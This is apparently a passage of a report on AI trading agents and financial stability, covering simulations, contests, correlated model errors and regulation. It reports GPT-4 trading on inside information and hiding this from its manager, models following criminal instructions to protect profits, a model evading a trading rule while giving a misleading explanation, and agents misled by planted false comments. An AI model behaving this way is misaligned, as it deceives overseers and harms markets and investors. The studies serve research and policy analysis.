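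Intent is also hard to find. The engineers told the systems to maximise profit, which is lawful, and may not have known that the systems would all limit their trading. The systems' tables contain only estimates of profit. No single order looks suspicious either, because large investors routinely trade less than they could to avoid moving the price. When biased learning causes the collusion, investigators have no threat or punishment to find.

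Existing law could deal more easily with a system that enlarged shocks than with one that learned to collude. Hall pointed out that the FCA already uses its market abuse rules against people who enlarge shocks, and that managers answer for what their algorithms do. He also suggested training such systems on the rule book, but a rule book that forbids agreements would not stop traders from colluding without an agreement. A law could instead prohibit the result, such as profits far above the competitive level. Enforcing it would require a competitive benchmark, which is hard to establish outside a simulator, and a way to distinguish collusion from the ordinary success of a firm with better forecasts.

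## Language-model traders that work from written instructions

The simulated traders that learned to collude had a profit formula as their goal. A language-model agent receives a paragraph or more of ordinary language, which can include instructions that no formula or settings screen can express, such as "don't embarrass the firm". But these instructions are less precise. The 2010 sell algorithm applied its 9% rule the same way every minute, whereas two language models can respond differently to the same sentence, as can one model on two occasions.

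Experiments with language-model traders suggest three difficulties in instructing them. An instruction may have more than one reasonable meaning, a profit target may conflict with a rule, and irrelevant details may change what the trader does.

### A profit target against a rule

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave an early demonstration of such a conflict in 2023. Its researchers Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, trade in a simulation. Under pressure to perform, it traded on inside information, meaning non-public facts about a company, and then hid the reason from its manager. Eric So (2026) cites the study in *The Profit Alignment Problem* as evidence that performance pressure can lead to deception.

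The concealment matters as much as the trade, because a manager who is given a false explanation has no reason to investigate. This was a model failure if the agent's instructions are taken to include the law, and a specification error if they include only the goal of making money.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later tests have mostly used other tasks. To test a milder conflict, So used eight models of the 2025 generation, each from a different developer. Each model acted as a financial operations assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and read one internal document. In one such document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the company told its board only when there were five. The prompt also contained a policy of telling the board about trends that could foreshadow a serious incident. In some runs,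 So also told the model that its "primary objective" was to maximise profitability and warned it against both needless alarms and missed risks.

Adding the profit objective cut the share of runs in which the models recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models also rated the same facts as less severe. Their written reasoning acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of runs with or without the objective, so they had not overlooked it.

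A follow-up with four models compared prompts that gave other objectives with a prompt that gave no objective. The share of answers that dismissed the risk rose by 7.2 percentage points when the prompt asked for "sound business judgment", while a safety objective changed it by 0.6 points. Asking for both profit and safety raised the share by 6.4 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Adding safety to a profit objective may therefore do little to cancel the effect of asking for profit.

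Because So deliberately chose cases on which competent reviewers could disagree, fewer warnings to the board do not necessarily mean worse decisions. A firm that calls profit the primary objective has also arguably received what it asked for. So's answer is that firms will write such instructions without intending this result, which would make it a specification error.

The effect also varied widely between models. Dismissals rose by more than 15 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini but hardly at all for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. In a small preliminary test, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer. When So repeated the experiment with cases from investment management, dismissals rose from 66.7% to 76.7%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

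*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a harsher test in a corporate role outside trading. Of 16 models told to protect a company's profits, 12 followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted included GPT 5.2 and the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5, so age alone does not explain the difference.

Human supervision only partly addresses this problem. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects agents in the near term to work mainly as supervised assistants and monitoring systems. If an agent chooses what its supervisor reads, the supervisor's final decision is a weaker safeguard.

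### Alpha Arena: one prompt, six traders

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, one of the exchanges hit by the crypto crash eight days earlier. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes this contest, the first season of Alpha Arena. Four models were American (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen3-Max).

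Every two or three minutes, each model received the same instructions and numerical market data, with no news, along with the state of its own account. The models could use perpetual futures to bet on a rise or fall in any of six cryptocurrencies, and could hold or close existing positions. They set the size and leverage of each position. Their goal was to maximise profit, and they also received a running measure of their return relative to risk.

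The models filled this gap in different ways. Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's. Claude almost never bet on prices falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini made such bets much more often. Gemini traded the most, and Grok usually traded the least. All of this behaviour was compatible with the instruction to maximise profit, so an owner could not have predicted from the prompt how much risk a model would take with the money.

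One trade shows how large that risk could be. On 19 October, Claude had an account worth $10,259 and already held $12,387 of the cryptocurrency XRP. It then bought about $67,000 of bitcoin, bringing its total position to nearly eight times the value of the account. It planned to sell if bitcoin fell by 1.5%, which would have cost it a tenth of its money. Bitcoin instead rose to Claude's target in about 16 hours. By then the account was up roughly 23%, but Claude still finished the season with a loss.

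The prompt had encouraged large positions because, in early trials, the models traded too often and fees used up their small gains. Nof1 responded by requiring a plan for closing each position, encouraging fewer and larger bets, allowing leverage, and tying the size of each bet to the model's stated confidence. But it also found that stated confidence seemed unrelated to results, which made it a poor basis for sizing bets. Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, regardless of how they performed.

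Nof1's prompt was also ambiguous because it used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably, although the two can differ in an account with open positions. The models sometimes guessed correctly and sometimes failed to settle on an action. Defining the terms solved the problem. Nof1 argues that a reliable agent should adopt a clear assumption and carry on, but stopping to ask would often be safer for a trader using leverage, because a wrong assumption about how much money is available could lead to forced liquidation.

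A trial with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced another conflict between a rule and a goal. Nof1 temporarily barred the model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's private reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a command to change its trading plan, gave a neutral explanation that again differed from its reasoning, and went back to holding. This complied with the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. However, the rule was poor because it pushed the model to act even when its reasoning gave no grounds for a trade.

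### Why one short contest cannot rank trading skill

Four of the six models had lost money when the season ended on 3 November, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Only DeepSeek and Qwen made money. GPT-5 lost the most. Protos puts its loss at 63%, but the final balance of $4,126 reported by ForkLog implies 59%.

A week earlier, both of these had more than doubled their stakes. *Zero alpha* (2025), an independent analysis, compares the models with a simulated strategy that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. The random strategy matched the best model's result at that point about 10% of the time. A contest has several entrants, though, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do this well is

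1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

The true figure is probably lower because the entrants all traded the same six coins and so tended to win and lose together. Even so, the leader of a contest has to be compared with the luckiest of several random traders. By the end of the season, none of the models had done better than chance.

Nof1 had warned that a single short season could not identify the best trading model. Grok 4.2 won Nof1's next contest in December with an average gain of 12% across four competitions, and GPT-5.1 came second, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Their predecessors, Grok 4 and GPT-5, had taken the last two places a month earlier. The new versions may have been better traders, but the reversal could also have been luck.

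Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect of luck by having six models trade three past periods of the American stock market, in 91 runs. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market and common investment styles does not explain.

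Wang's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long a contest would have to last. With about a year of daily returns, the typical error in a run's annual alpha was 7.2 points. This error grows as the test gets shorter, in proportion to the square root of the time lost, so for a contest of 16 days it would be about

7.2 × √(365 / 16) ≈ 34 points

A result usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so a model would need an edge of nearly 70 percentage points a year for it to be detectable in a contest as short as Alpha Arena. The true figure would be higher, because this estimate is based on shares held without borrowing, and crypto prices swing much more.

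### Details that should not matter

Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and explained this order. Several models still read the list from oldest to newest, so a rising price would have looked like a falling one. This was a model failure, since the instruction was correct and complete. Nof1 reversed the list, which fixed the problem, presumably because the models had seen far more data ordered from oldest to newest. A conventional program would have made this mistake only if a programmer had written it into the code, and the program would then have repeated it every time.

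Nof1 also reports that its models were highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the prompt. This is harder to establish, because results vary even when the prompt stays the same. Wang's seeds set the aliases, such as "S01", that replaced company names in some of the runs. Runs with different seeds ended 5.2 points apart, but repeats with the same seed differed by 5.4 points. The repeats used slightly different code, which may have added a little to that gap. Still, these results don't suggest that swapping meaningless labels had any effect beyond the ordinary randomness of the models' answers.

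In 38 of 43 pairs of runs, the model took more market risk when it saw real names and dates instead of aliases. The portfolio's beta rose by 0.21 on average, so it would lose about 2.1 percentage points more if the market fell 10%. A model may know something useful about a company from its name, but names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts in Wang's test. Developers who disguise past data so that a model cannot remember what happened could therefore underestimate the risk the agent will take with real names.

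### A market made up of language models

Alpha Arena's accounts were too small to affect crypto prices. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated a market of language-model traders to study how such traders might move prices. They adapted a design that the economist Vernon Smith and colleagues introduced in 1988 to study bubbles among human traders.

Most of the comparisons below come from markets with 20 agents running on the same model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and its instructions were to maximise its own earnings. In each of 20 periods the agents forecast prices and submitted orders, and a computer chose the price at which the most shares would change hands. They could not borrow or sell shares they did not own. Cash earned 5% per period, and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. The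 experimenters bought back all shares at a fixed price at the end, so a share was worth

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

throughout. At a price of 24, the average dividend would be less than 3% of the cost, well below the interest on cash. Buying at that price makes sense only for someone who expects to sell at an even higher one.

Averaged over all the markets, prices rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, with trading heaviest near the peak, but the results differed greatly between models. The largest bubbles formed when all the agents ran on GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B, with a typical gap between price and value of more than 10. The price stayed almost exactly at 14 when the agents ran on DeepSeek V3 or on Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Llama 3.1 70B. A firm that updates the model behind an agent could therefore greatly change the agent's behaviour without changing the prompt, though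 in this case the change was an improvement.

The agents shared some well-known human biases. They tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, which economists call the disposition effect. They also expected recent price changes to continue. A 10% rise in the latest period added about 1.2 percentage points to the return they forecast for the current period and about 6 points to their forecast for ten periods ahead. Human investors often act only weakly on their forecasts, but these agents traded strongly on theirs, so a mistaken forecast quickly led them to buy, which raised the price and seemed to confirm the forecast.

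The agents kept written notes, which another language model scored for signs of 20 habits of thought. During bubbles, the agents more often wrote that the price was too high but that they could profit by selling to a later buyer. This is a reasonable way for one trader to follow the instruction "maximise your earnings", but it cannot work for everyone, because somebody has to hold the overpriced shares at the end.

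Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompts for every agent in a market. Prompts that encouraged agents to follow price trends, or to ride a bubble and sell later, made bubbles larger. Prompts that told agents to give less weight to recent trends and focus on the share's constant value made bubbles smaller. The effects were around 5 for the first group of prompts and around 2 for the second. Ouyang and Sui describe these numbers as changes in the scores for the agents' reasoning, but those scores run only from 0 to 1, so the numbers are more likely to be changes in price.

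The experiment supports the claim that prompts can affect a whole market, but it is weaker evidence that they could stabilise a real one. The calming prompts directed agents to a value that was known and never changed, whereas investors in real shares disagree about what a company is worth. In a real market, agents told to concentrate on the true value would each have to estimate it, and if they all ran on the same model, they might all make the same mistake.

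Other evidence also suggests that bubbles are not inevitable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports on similar markets in which prices usually stayed near the fundamental value, closer to textbook behaviour than in markets with human traders. The studies are compatible if the outcome depends mainly on the model, as the differences within Ouyang and Sui's own results indicate. Ouyang and Sui also acknowledge that the models' training data probably included descriptions of these classic experiments. An agent's behaviour could therefore partly reflect those descriptions of how people behave.

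### Do language models understand what an owner leaves unsaid?

The best argument for written instructions is that language models already have much of the background knowledge that older trading programs lacked. Their training data include laws, textbooks and many descriptions of what employers want. The algorithm that sold E-minis in 2010 could take its owner's concern about price into account only if someone entered a limit, whereas a language model might infer that concern without one.

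So's experiments offer some support for this. When the danger was clear, as with an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm whatever its objective. A conventional program would have needed a specific rule for that hazard. The ability to handle unanticipated situations is an advantage because they caused much of the trouble in earlier cases.

But a model can understand an intention without acting on it. The models that kept warnings from the board had almost always acknowledged the risk in their reasoning, and GPT-4 would have had little reason to hide its insider trade unless it had some indication that its manager would object. Better understanding alone would not solve this problem, because the models seem to have understood well enough and given profit more weight. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that the usual training in being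 helpful and harmless does not teach a model the rules that financial firms must follow.

Some models also take instructions more literally than the optimistic view suggests. Lopez Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that simulated traders kept following their assigned strategy even when it lost money, and did not try to make money unless told to. An owner who forgot to mention losses would have the same problem as with an older algorithm. This literalness could be useful if it let owners control agents by writing down every important rule.

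Wang's results suggest that this works only in part. One version of the prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its portfolio in cash when markets were uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. The model's holdings of shares fell by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. Wang concludes that agents carry out written rules reliably, but the model must have cut its holdings further than the rule required. Even a fully invested portfolio would have needed to sell only 30 points of shares to comply, and only in the markets the rule covered. The excess caution did no harm here, but an owner who relied on the wording would have underestimated how much the agent would sell.

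## Simulated markets in which many AI agents make the same mistake

A single trader's mistake usually does limited harm, because others can profit by correcting it. If one fund sells a share too cheaply, other investors buy it and the price recovers. But if most traders use the same model and misjudge the share in the same way, few are left to correct the price.

Hall's 2024 speech imagined a second trading network besides Flo, called "Val", which estimates what assets are worth, buys those that look cheap and sells those that look expensive. One such network could make prices more accurate, but Hall worried that widespread use of deep networks could leave markets brittle and highly correlated. If a hundred firms ran versions of Val that misvalued an asset in the same way, their orders would push its price towards the same wrong value.

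### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

Suppose n agents each forecast what a share is worth. Their errors average zero over time and have variance s², so s is the typical size of an error. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

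The table shows the typical error of the average forecast when s is $10.

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $7.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $7.07 |

With 100 agents, the typical error is 0.10s if their errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about 0.71s, roughly the same as for two agents with unrelated errors. Adding more agents shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the typical error never falls below s√r.

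### How similar are language models?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated this correlation for seven language models. Each model traded in 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap and compared what remained. A single model's remaining variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 would persist no matter how many models were averaged. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, close to the right-hand column of the table.

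More capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to finance, had more similar trading patterns. Sharing a developer made no significant difference to how similar two models were, which suggests that a firm can't get much independence just by using several suppliers. But the 21 pairs in this analysis came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The remaining correlation was also not all error. If every model sensibly trades less when volatility is high, this raises the measured correlation too.

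Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who placed random orders. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, and the models received a signal of this value. The larger the models' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Because the models were all correct, their similarity did no harm here and even helped.

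The results reversed when every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. If the price is 100 and the signal shows 120, an agent that believes these comments will sell when it should buy. In a market with only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

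However, the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. In a real market, traders would also see true reports, and false ones would not reach everyone at once. Models also differ in how easily they are misled. *Fin-Bias* (2026) replaced analysts' real ratings of companies with false ones and measured how far models followed them, with scores ranging from 10% to 60%. Agents running a mixture of models might therefore make less uniform mistakes than agents all running the same one.

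### Portfolio insurance in 1987 and quantitative funds in 2007

Shared trading rules harmed markets long before language models existed. In the 1980s many pension funds tried to limit their losses with "portfolio insurance", a trading formula that sold shares or futures as prices fell. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites estimates that such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares, and notes that a few institutions did much of the selling.

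A simple version of the formula shows why this was dangerous. Suppose a fund has $100 and wants never to have less than $80. It holds three times the $20 difference, or $60, in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund loses $6 and has $94. The difference is now $14, so the formula allows only $42 in shares. The fund has $54 in shares, so it must sell $12 worth. If $60 billion of shares were managed this way, a 10% fall would lead to $12 billion of sales, and if those sales pushed prices down further, the funds would have to sell more.

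The formula assumes that somebody else will buy the fund's shares, but that assumption fails when many funds use the formula. Nobody could find this specification error by examining one fund.

In August 2007, quantitative equity funds, which choose shares with statistical models, owned many of the same shares and had sold many of the same others short. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, also one of Ross's co-authors, concluded that one or more large funds had probably closed their positions in a hurry that month. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds lost money and closed positions too, while the market as a whole moved much less. As at LTCM, similar holdings and borrowed money made these losses possible even if the funds' forecasts were right.

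### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Kohli's simulation compares the danger of similar opinions with that of similar selling rules. Its AI advisers manage portfolios of 20 American shares and cash for many clients. They form opinions about each share, and automatic rules reduce a client's holdings when volatility rises or the client has lost more than 15%.

The opinions were not very diverse. One provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculates that if advisers were equally concentrated, all the clients together would behave like about two independent investors. Dividing the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would raise this only to 3.5, because Kohli assumes a correlation of 0.48 between models from different providers.

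Yet using more providers barely changed the worst market-wide falls that the agents caused, because these came from the automatic rules. The rules sold all shares at once, as portfolio insurance had, whereas opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The falls shrank by 63% when Kohli varied the rules' settings between clients, spread trades over several days and limited the agents' share of trading.

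This result depends heavily on how much freedom the advisers have. In the simulation, an opinion can shift a portfolio only slightly from a fixed mix of shares and cash, so there would not be much selling even if every adviser believed all shares were overpriced. The models in Alpha Arena had no such limit. Kohli's work is therefore weak evidence that identical opinions are safe, though it is good evidence that identical risk rules are dangerous.

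### The European Central Bank's experiment with a fund

In a run on a bank or fund, people withdraw money partly because they expect others to do so. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, tested how AI investors behave in this situation.

The simulated fund has 50 investors, each with one share. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem, which means taking their money out now, or to stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money quickly, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays later receives

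2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems, 1.00 when 20 investors redeem and 0.79 when all 29 of the others do. An investor should therefore stay if most others will stay and leave if most others will leave. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is better whatever the others do.

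In a second version, the fund can default. It pays investors who stay as if θ were 1, but only with probability θ, and otherwise pays them nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average payoff should make the same choices.

#### Q-learning investors

One group of investors used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that led simulated traders to collude. Without default risk, all 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. With default risk, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.85. At that level, staying pays 1.70 on average if nobody redeems and 1.11 even if everyone else does, so every investor who redeemed for 1 made a mistake.

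Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. When θ = 0.8, the fund defaults one time in five, and staying pays 1.60 on average if everyone stays. The learning rule gives each new result a weight of 0.1, so a default reduces the investor's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce the estimate from 1.60 to 0.94. This happens in only about one in 3,000 sequences of five, but training lasted 500,000 rounds.

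Once the estimate is below 1, the investor redeems and rarely tries staying again, so the error can persist, as the colluding traders' low estimates of large orders did. Unlike those traders, who profited from their bias, these investors all lose from theirs. Each departure also reduces the payoff for those who stay, so their estimates start to fall too. This is a model failure because the reward formula was correct but the investors failed to maximise it.

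The size of the rare loss mattered a great deal. When Anand and colleagues had the fund pay 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, and adjusted its other payments to keep the average the same, the investors no longer redeemed in conditions where staying was always better. Slower learning delayed the run but didn't remove its cause. The problem got worse in another variation, where the fund could run out of cash before paying everyone who redeemed, and investors kept redeeming until θ was about 0.95.

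#### Language-model investors

The other group consisted of separate copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. They all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77. Default risk made almost no difference. When fundamentals were strong, they were clearly safer than the Q-learning investors.

Between these values, the copies disagreed, even though they had identical prompts and the researchers had set the model to be as consistent as possible. They disagreed because nothing in the prompt indicated what the others would do. Some copies expected everyone to stay, some expected everyone to leave, and others assumed that each choice was equally likely. Poor arithmetic was not the cause. At θ = 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 others redeem, and the copies' reasoning put this threshold at 13.6 on average.

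This makes redemptions hard to predict, so it is harder for a fund manager to decide how much cash to hold. It can also limit the damage. If half of the 30 investors redeem, the fund has to sell assets worth 18.75, compared with 37.5 if they all do.

The copies became more predictable when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the exact figure. They all reasoned that investors would redeem if their estimates fell below a certain level, and the results closely matched economic theory. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, depending on the estimates they received. With imprecise estimates and no default risk, the Q-learning investors redeemed more than theory predicts but did not all leave. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, instead calls Q-learning investors "unresponsive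 to such signals". That description better fits the version with default risk.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Anand and colleagues kept the payoffs but removed all mention of funds and investing, fewer copies redeemed. They suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. If so, an owner could make a run more likely without changing the goal or the facts in the prompt.

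All of the language-model investors ran on the same model, so copies of one model disagreed with each other. A different model might consistently predict that others will stay, which would prevent runs in the middle range, or that they will leave, which would cause a run every time.

### Two theories of shared AI systems

#### When agents see the market in the same way

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) distinguishes between agents making similar forecasts and agents having similar representations, meaning that they turn raw market data into the same features before forecasting. For example, two agents might reduce all their data to the recent trend and recent volatility. If one weights the trend heavily and the other lightly, their forecasts will often differ. But both will miss a danger that doesn't affect either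 feature, such as a lender about to fail.

Qiu and Han express this as a limit on how far two agents' forecasts can differ:

difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × (difference in weights) + C₂ × (difference in representations)

C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the model and the market conditions. If the agents share a representation, the last term is zero and their forecasts can differ only if their weights do. The formula gives only an upper limit on the difference between forecasts, and it does not show how similar agents must be for a market to become unstable. Agents with the same features can still disagree strongly in a crisis if the features take extreme values and the agents weight them differently.

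In the theory's second step, Qiu and Han use a trading rule to explain how similar forecasts can lead to a crash. Without trading costs or leverage limits, an agent's position equals its forecast divided by the product of its risk aversion and the variance of recent returns. If volatility halves, the position becomes four times as large. Agents therefore build large positions during long calm periods, and they all have to cut them by three quarters when volatility returns to its earlier level. Trading costs make agents adjust more slowly, so positions can build up unnoticed. The market maker also charges more for trading as its own inventory grows, which makes a simultaneous sale more expensive.

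The model assumes several of these conditions: it has only one asset, every agent uses the same measure of volatility, and the equations make the agents' representations drift towards a common standard. Qiu and Han's draft presents the resulting instability as a hypothesis for experiments, but it proposes a useful test, which compares groups of agents that are equally alike in their forecasts but not equally alike in their representations. If the theory is right, a supervisor who looked only at forecasts in calm markets would miss the danger.

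#### A loss that more agents cannot dilute

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a preliminary paper, Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board study agents built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many firms adapt for their own uses. They argue that the shared model keeps losses in the worst cases from falling below a certain level, however many agents there are. They measure these losses by expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

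Suppose each of 1,000 AI agents has a 1% chance per year of a fault that costs $1. The expected loss is $10 a year whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, the loss in the worst 1% of years averages about $19. If they come from a flaw in a model that all the agents share, so that every agent fails at once, that average is $1,000. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in those years falls towards one cent if faults are independent but stays at $1 if they are shared.

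The paper adds that agents that imitate each other can create a similar floor even if they don't share a fault, particularly if they imitate more under stress. Its main conclusion is that monitoring and intervening after the fact cannot remove the floor, so only reducing shared dependence in advance will work.

That conclusion depends largely on the assumption that some harmful actions are irreversible and that no review can stop them in time. This is true of some payments and of sales that have already bankrupted a borrower. The assumption fits other cases less well, because exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 flash crash and Bithumb recovered nearly all of the bitcoins it gave out by mistake. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their numbers as illustrative, so the theory shows that a floor can exist but not how high it is.

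Kohli's finding that more providers did not help does not necessarily contradict this advice, because the two analyses mostly concern different events. Kohli's agents were responding to falling prices, and their risk rules caused the damage. When Kohli instead considered a fault or attack at one provider, concentration at the level of consumer chatbots made the damage about 5.7 times as large as in a diversified market.

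### Could AI make traders more diverse?

Human traders also copy each other, and the funds in 1987 and 2007 sold together without AI. AI could reduce this herding by giving each investor advice based on their own needs. In Kohli's formula, such personal differences account for 40% of the variation in opinions. Without them, the clients would behave like 1.2 independent investors instead of two. Different models can also behave very differently, as they did in Alpha Arena and in the simulated bubbles.

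Tests of actual advice suggest that this diversity is fragile. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked four language models to build portfolios for different clients, with and without web search. Search made each portfolio more diversified, but with every model except GPT-4o it also made different clients' portfolios more alike, seemingly because the models found the same popular products. This made the clients more likely to gain and lose money together.

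The agents within a single firm can also be less varied than they appear. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and language models judge the results. According to the paper, if the same model does all the judging, its errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet", even though the methods themselves are ordinary calculations and remain different.

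The argument for diversity depends on whether AI systems' errors are more correlated than those of the people or older programs they would replace, and none of these studies makes that comparison. A correlation of 0.48 would be worse than that of human investors if their errors were correlated at 0.2, but better if they were correlated at 0.7. Kohli cites a related finding that language models' forecasts follow recent returns about three times as strongly as people's do. This suggests a larger common error, but it covers only one bias.

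### Project Logos and the limits of simulation

Central banks are building a more detailed test. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), announced in June, is a joint project of the BIS Innovation Hub, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will have language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information, move money and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to study markets under stress and ways of changing the agents' behaviour. BIS plans to produce a working prototype and a report, but has not yet published results.

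The comparison with rule-based managers could separate the effect of language models from that of automation in general. Breeden said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that the work should help identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders take the same action at once. If changing only one feature makes the agents sell together, that feature is a cause of herding within the simulation.

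Whether shared mistakes among AI agents matter in a real market depends on facts that a simulation has to assume, including how many agents there are and how similar they are. Several of these experiments filled an entire market or group of investors with AI, while professional traders still consider agents that trade for themselves "a long way off", according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). Firms also add their own data, prompts and risk limits to a common model and rarely disclose them, so it is unclear how similar real agents are.

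The behaviour of other market participants matters just as much. Ross and colleagues' market contained no independent investors who would buy once the price had fallen far enough, although such buyers helped end the 2010 flash crash. A simulation can show that a shared error would cause a crash if no such buyers came, but not how many would come or how often so many agents would make the same error.

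## Giving an AI the objective of financial stability

The simulated agents that fled a fund or inflated a bubble each acted to increase their own earnings. A central bank could instead instruct an AI to keep the whole financial system stable. The central bank would have good reason to try, since banks report far more data than its staff can read. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have warned since 2019, at first with Robert Macrae, that this objective is extremely hard to specify. They rely on economic theory and the history of crises, and have not tested AI systems themselves.

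*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) distinguishes microprudential from macroprudential regulation. Microprudential regulation covers everyday matters such as fraud, consumer protection and risk management at individual banks. Macroprudential regulation tries to prevent crises and to limit the damage when one happens. AI suits most microprudential work because supervisors see similar events many times, the rules rarely change between decisions, and mistakes do little damage. If a system wrongly blocks a payment as fraudulent, the customer complains and the system receives a correction.

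### Why stability resists specification

A system that learns from data needs examples, and there are very few systemic financial crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite figures showing that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, the 38 OECD members would together have about 35 crisis years in four decades, many of them part of the same global crisis of 2008.

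The few examples also differ in their details, although heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets and a lack of information about who is in trouble lie behind every crisis. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, show how hard it would have been to learn the warning signs of 2008 in advance. American lenders made subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, under state regulation. Federally regulated investment banks bought these loans, an insurer covered them through a London subsidiary, and European municipalities ended up owning some of the risk. Data on each step existed, but nobody knew which data to combine.

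The size of the losses would have been misleading too. Daníelsson and colleagues calculate that even if half of all subprime borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half the money, the loss would have been under $250 billion. The stock market crash of October 1987 cost American investors about $600 billion and had almost no effect on the wider economy. A system that had learned from 1987 to judge danger by the size of a loss would have rated subprime mortgages as a minor problem.

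The financial system reacts to attempts to control it, so more data would not be enough. Daníelsson and colleagues compare the risk in most statistical models to the risk of an asteroid hitting London, since the asteroid's path does not depend on what Londoners do. The risks that cause crises come mainly from people responding to each other and to the rules. If a regulator restricts one kind of lending, firms look for another kind that the rule does not cover, as Goodhart's law suggests. Past data can't show how firms would respond to a rule that nobody has tried. An AI could find out by experimenting, but Daníelsson and colleagues think legal objections alone would prevent it from testing policies on a live financial system.

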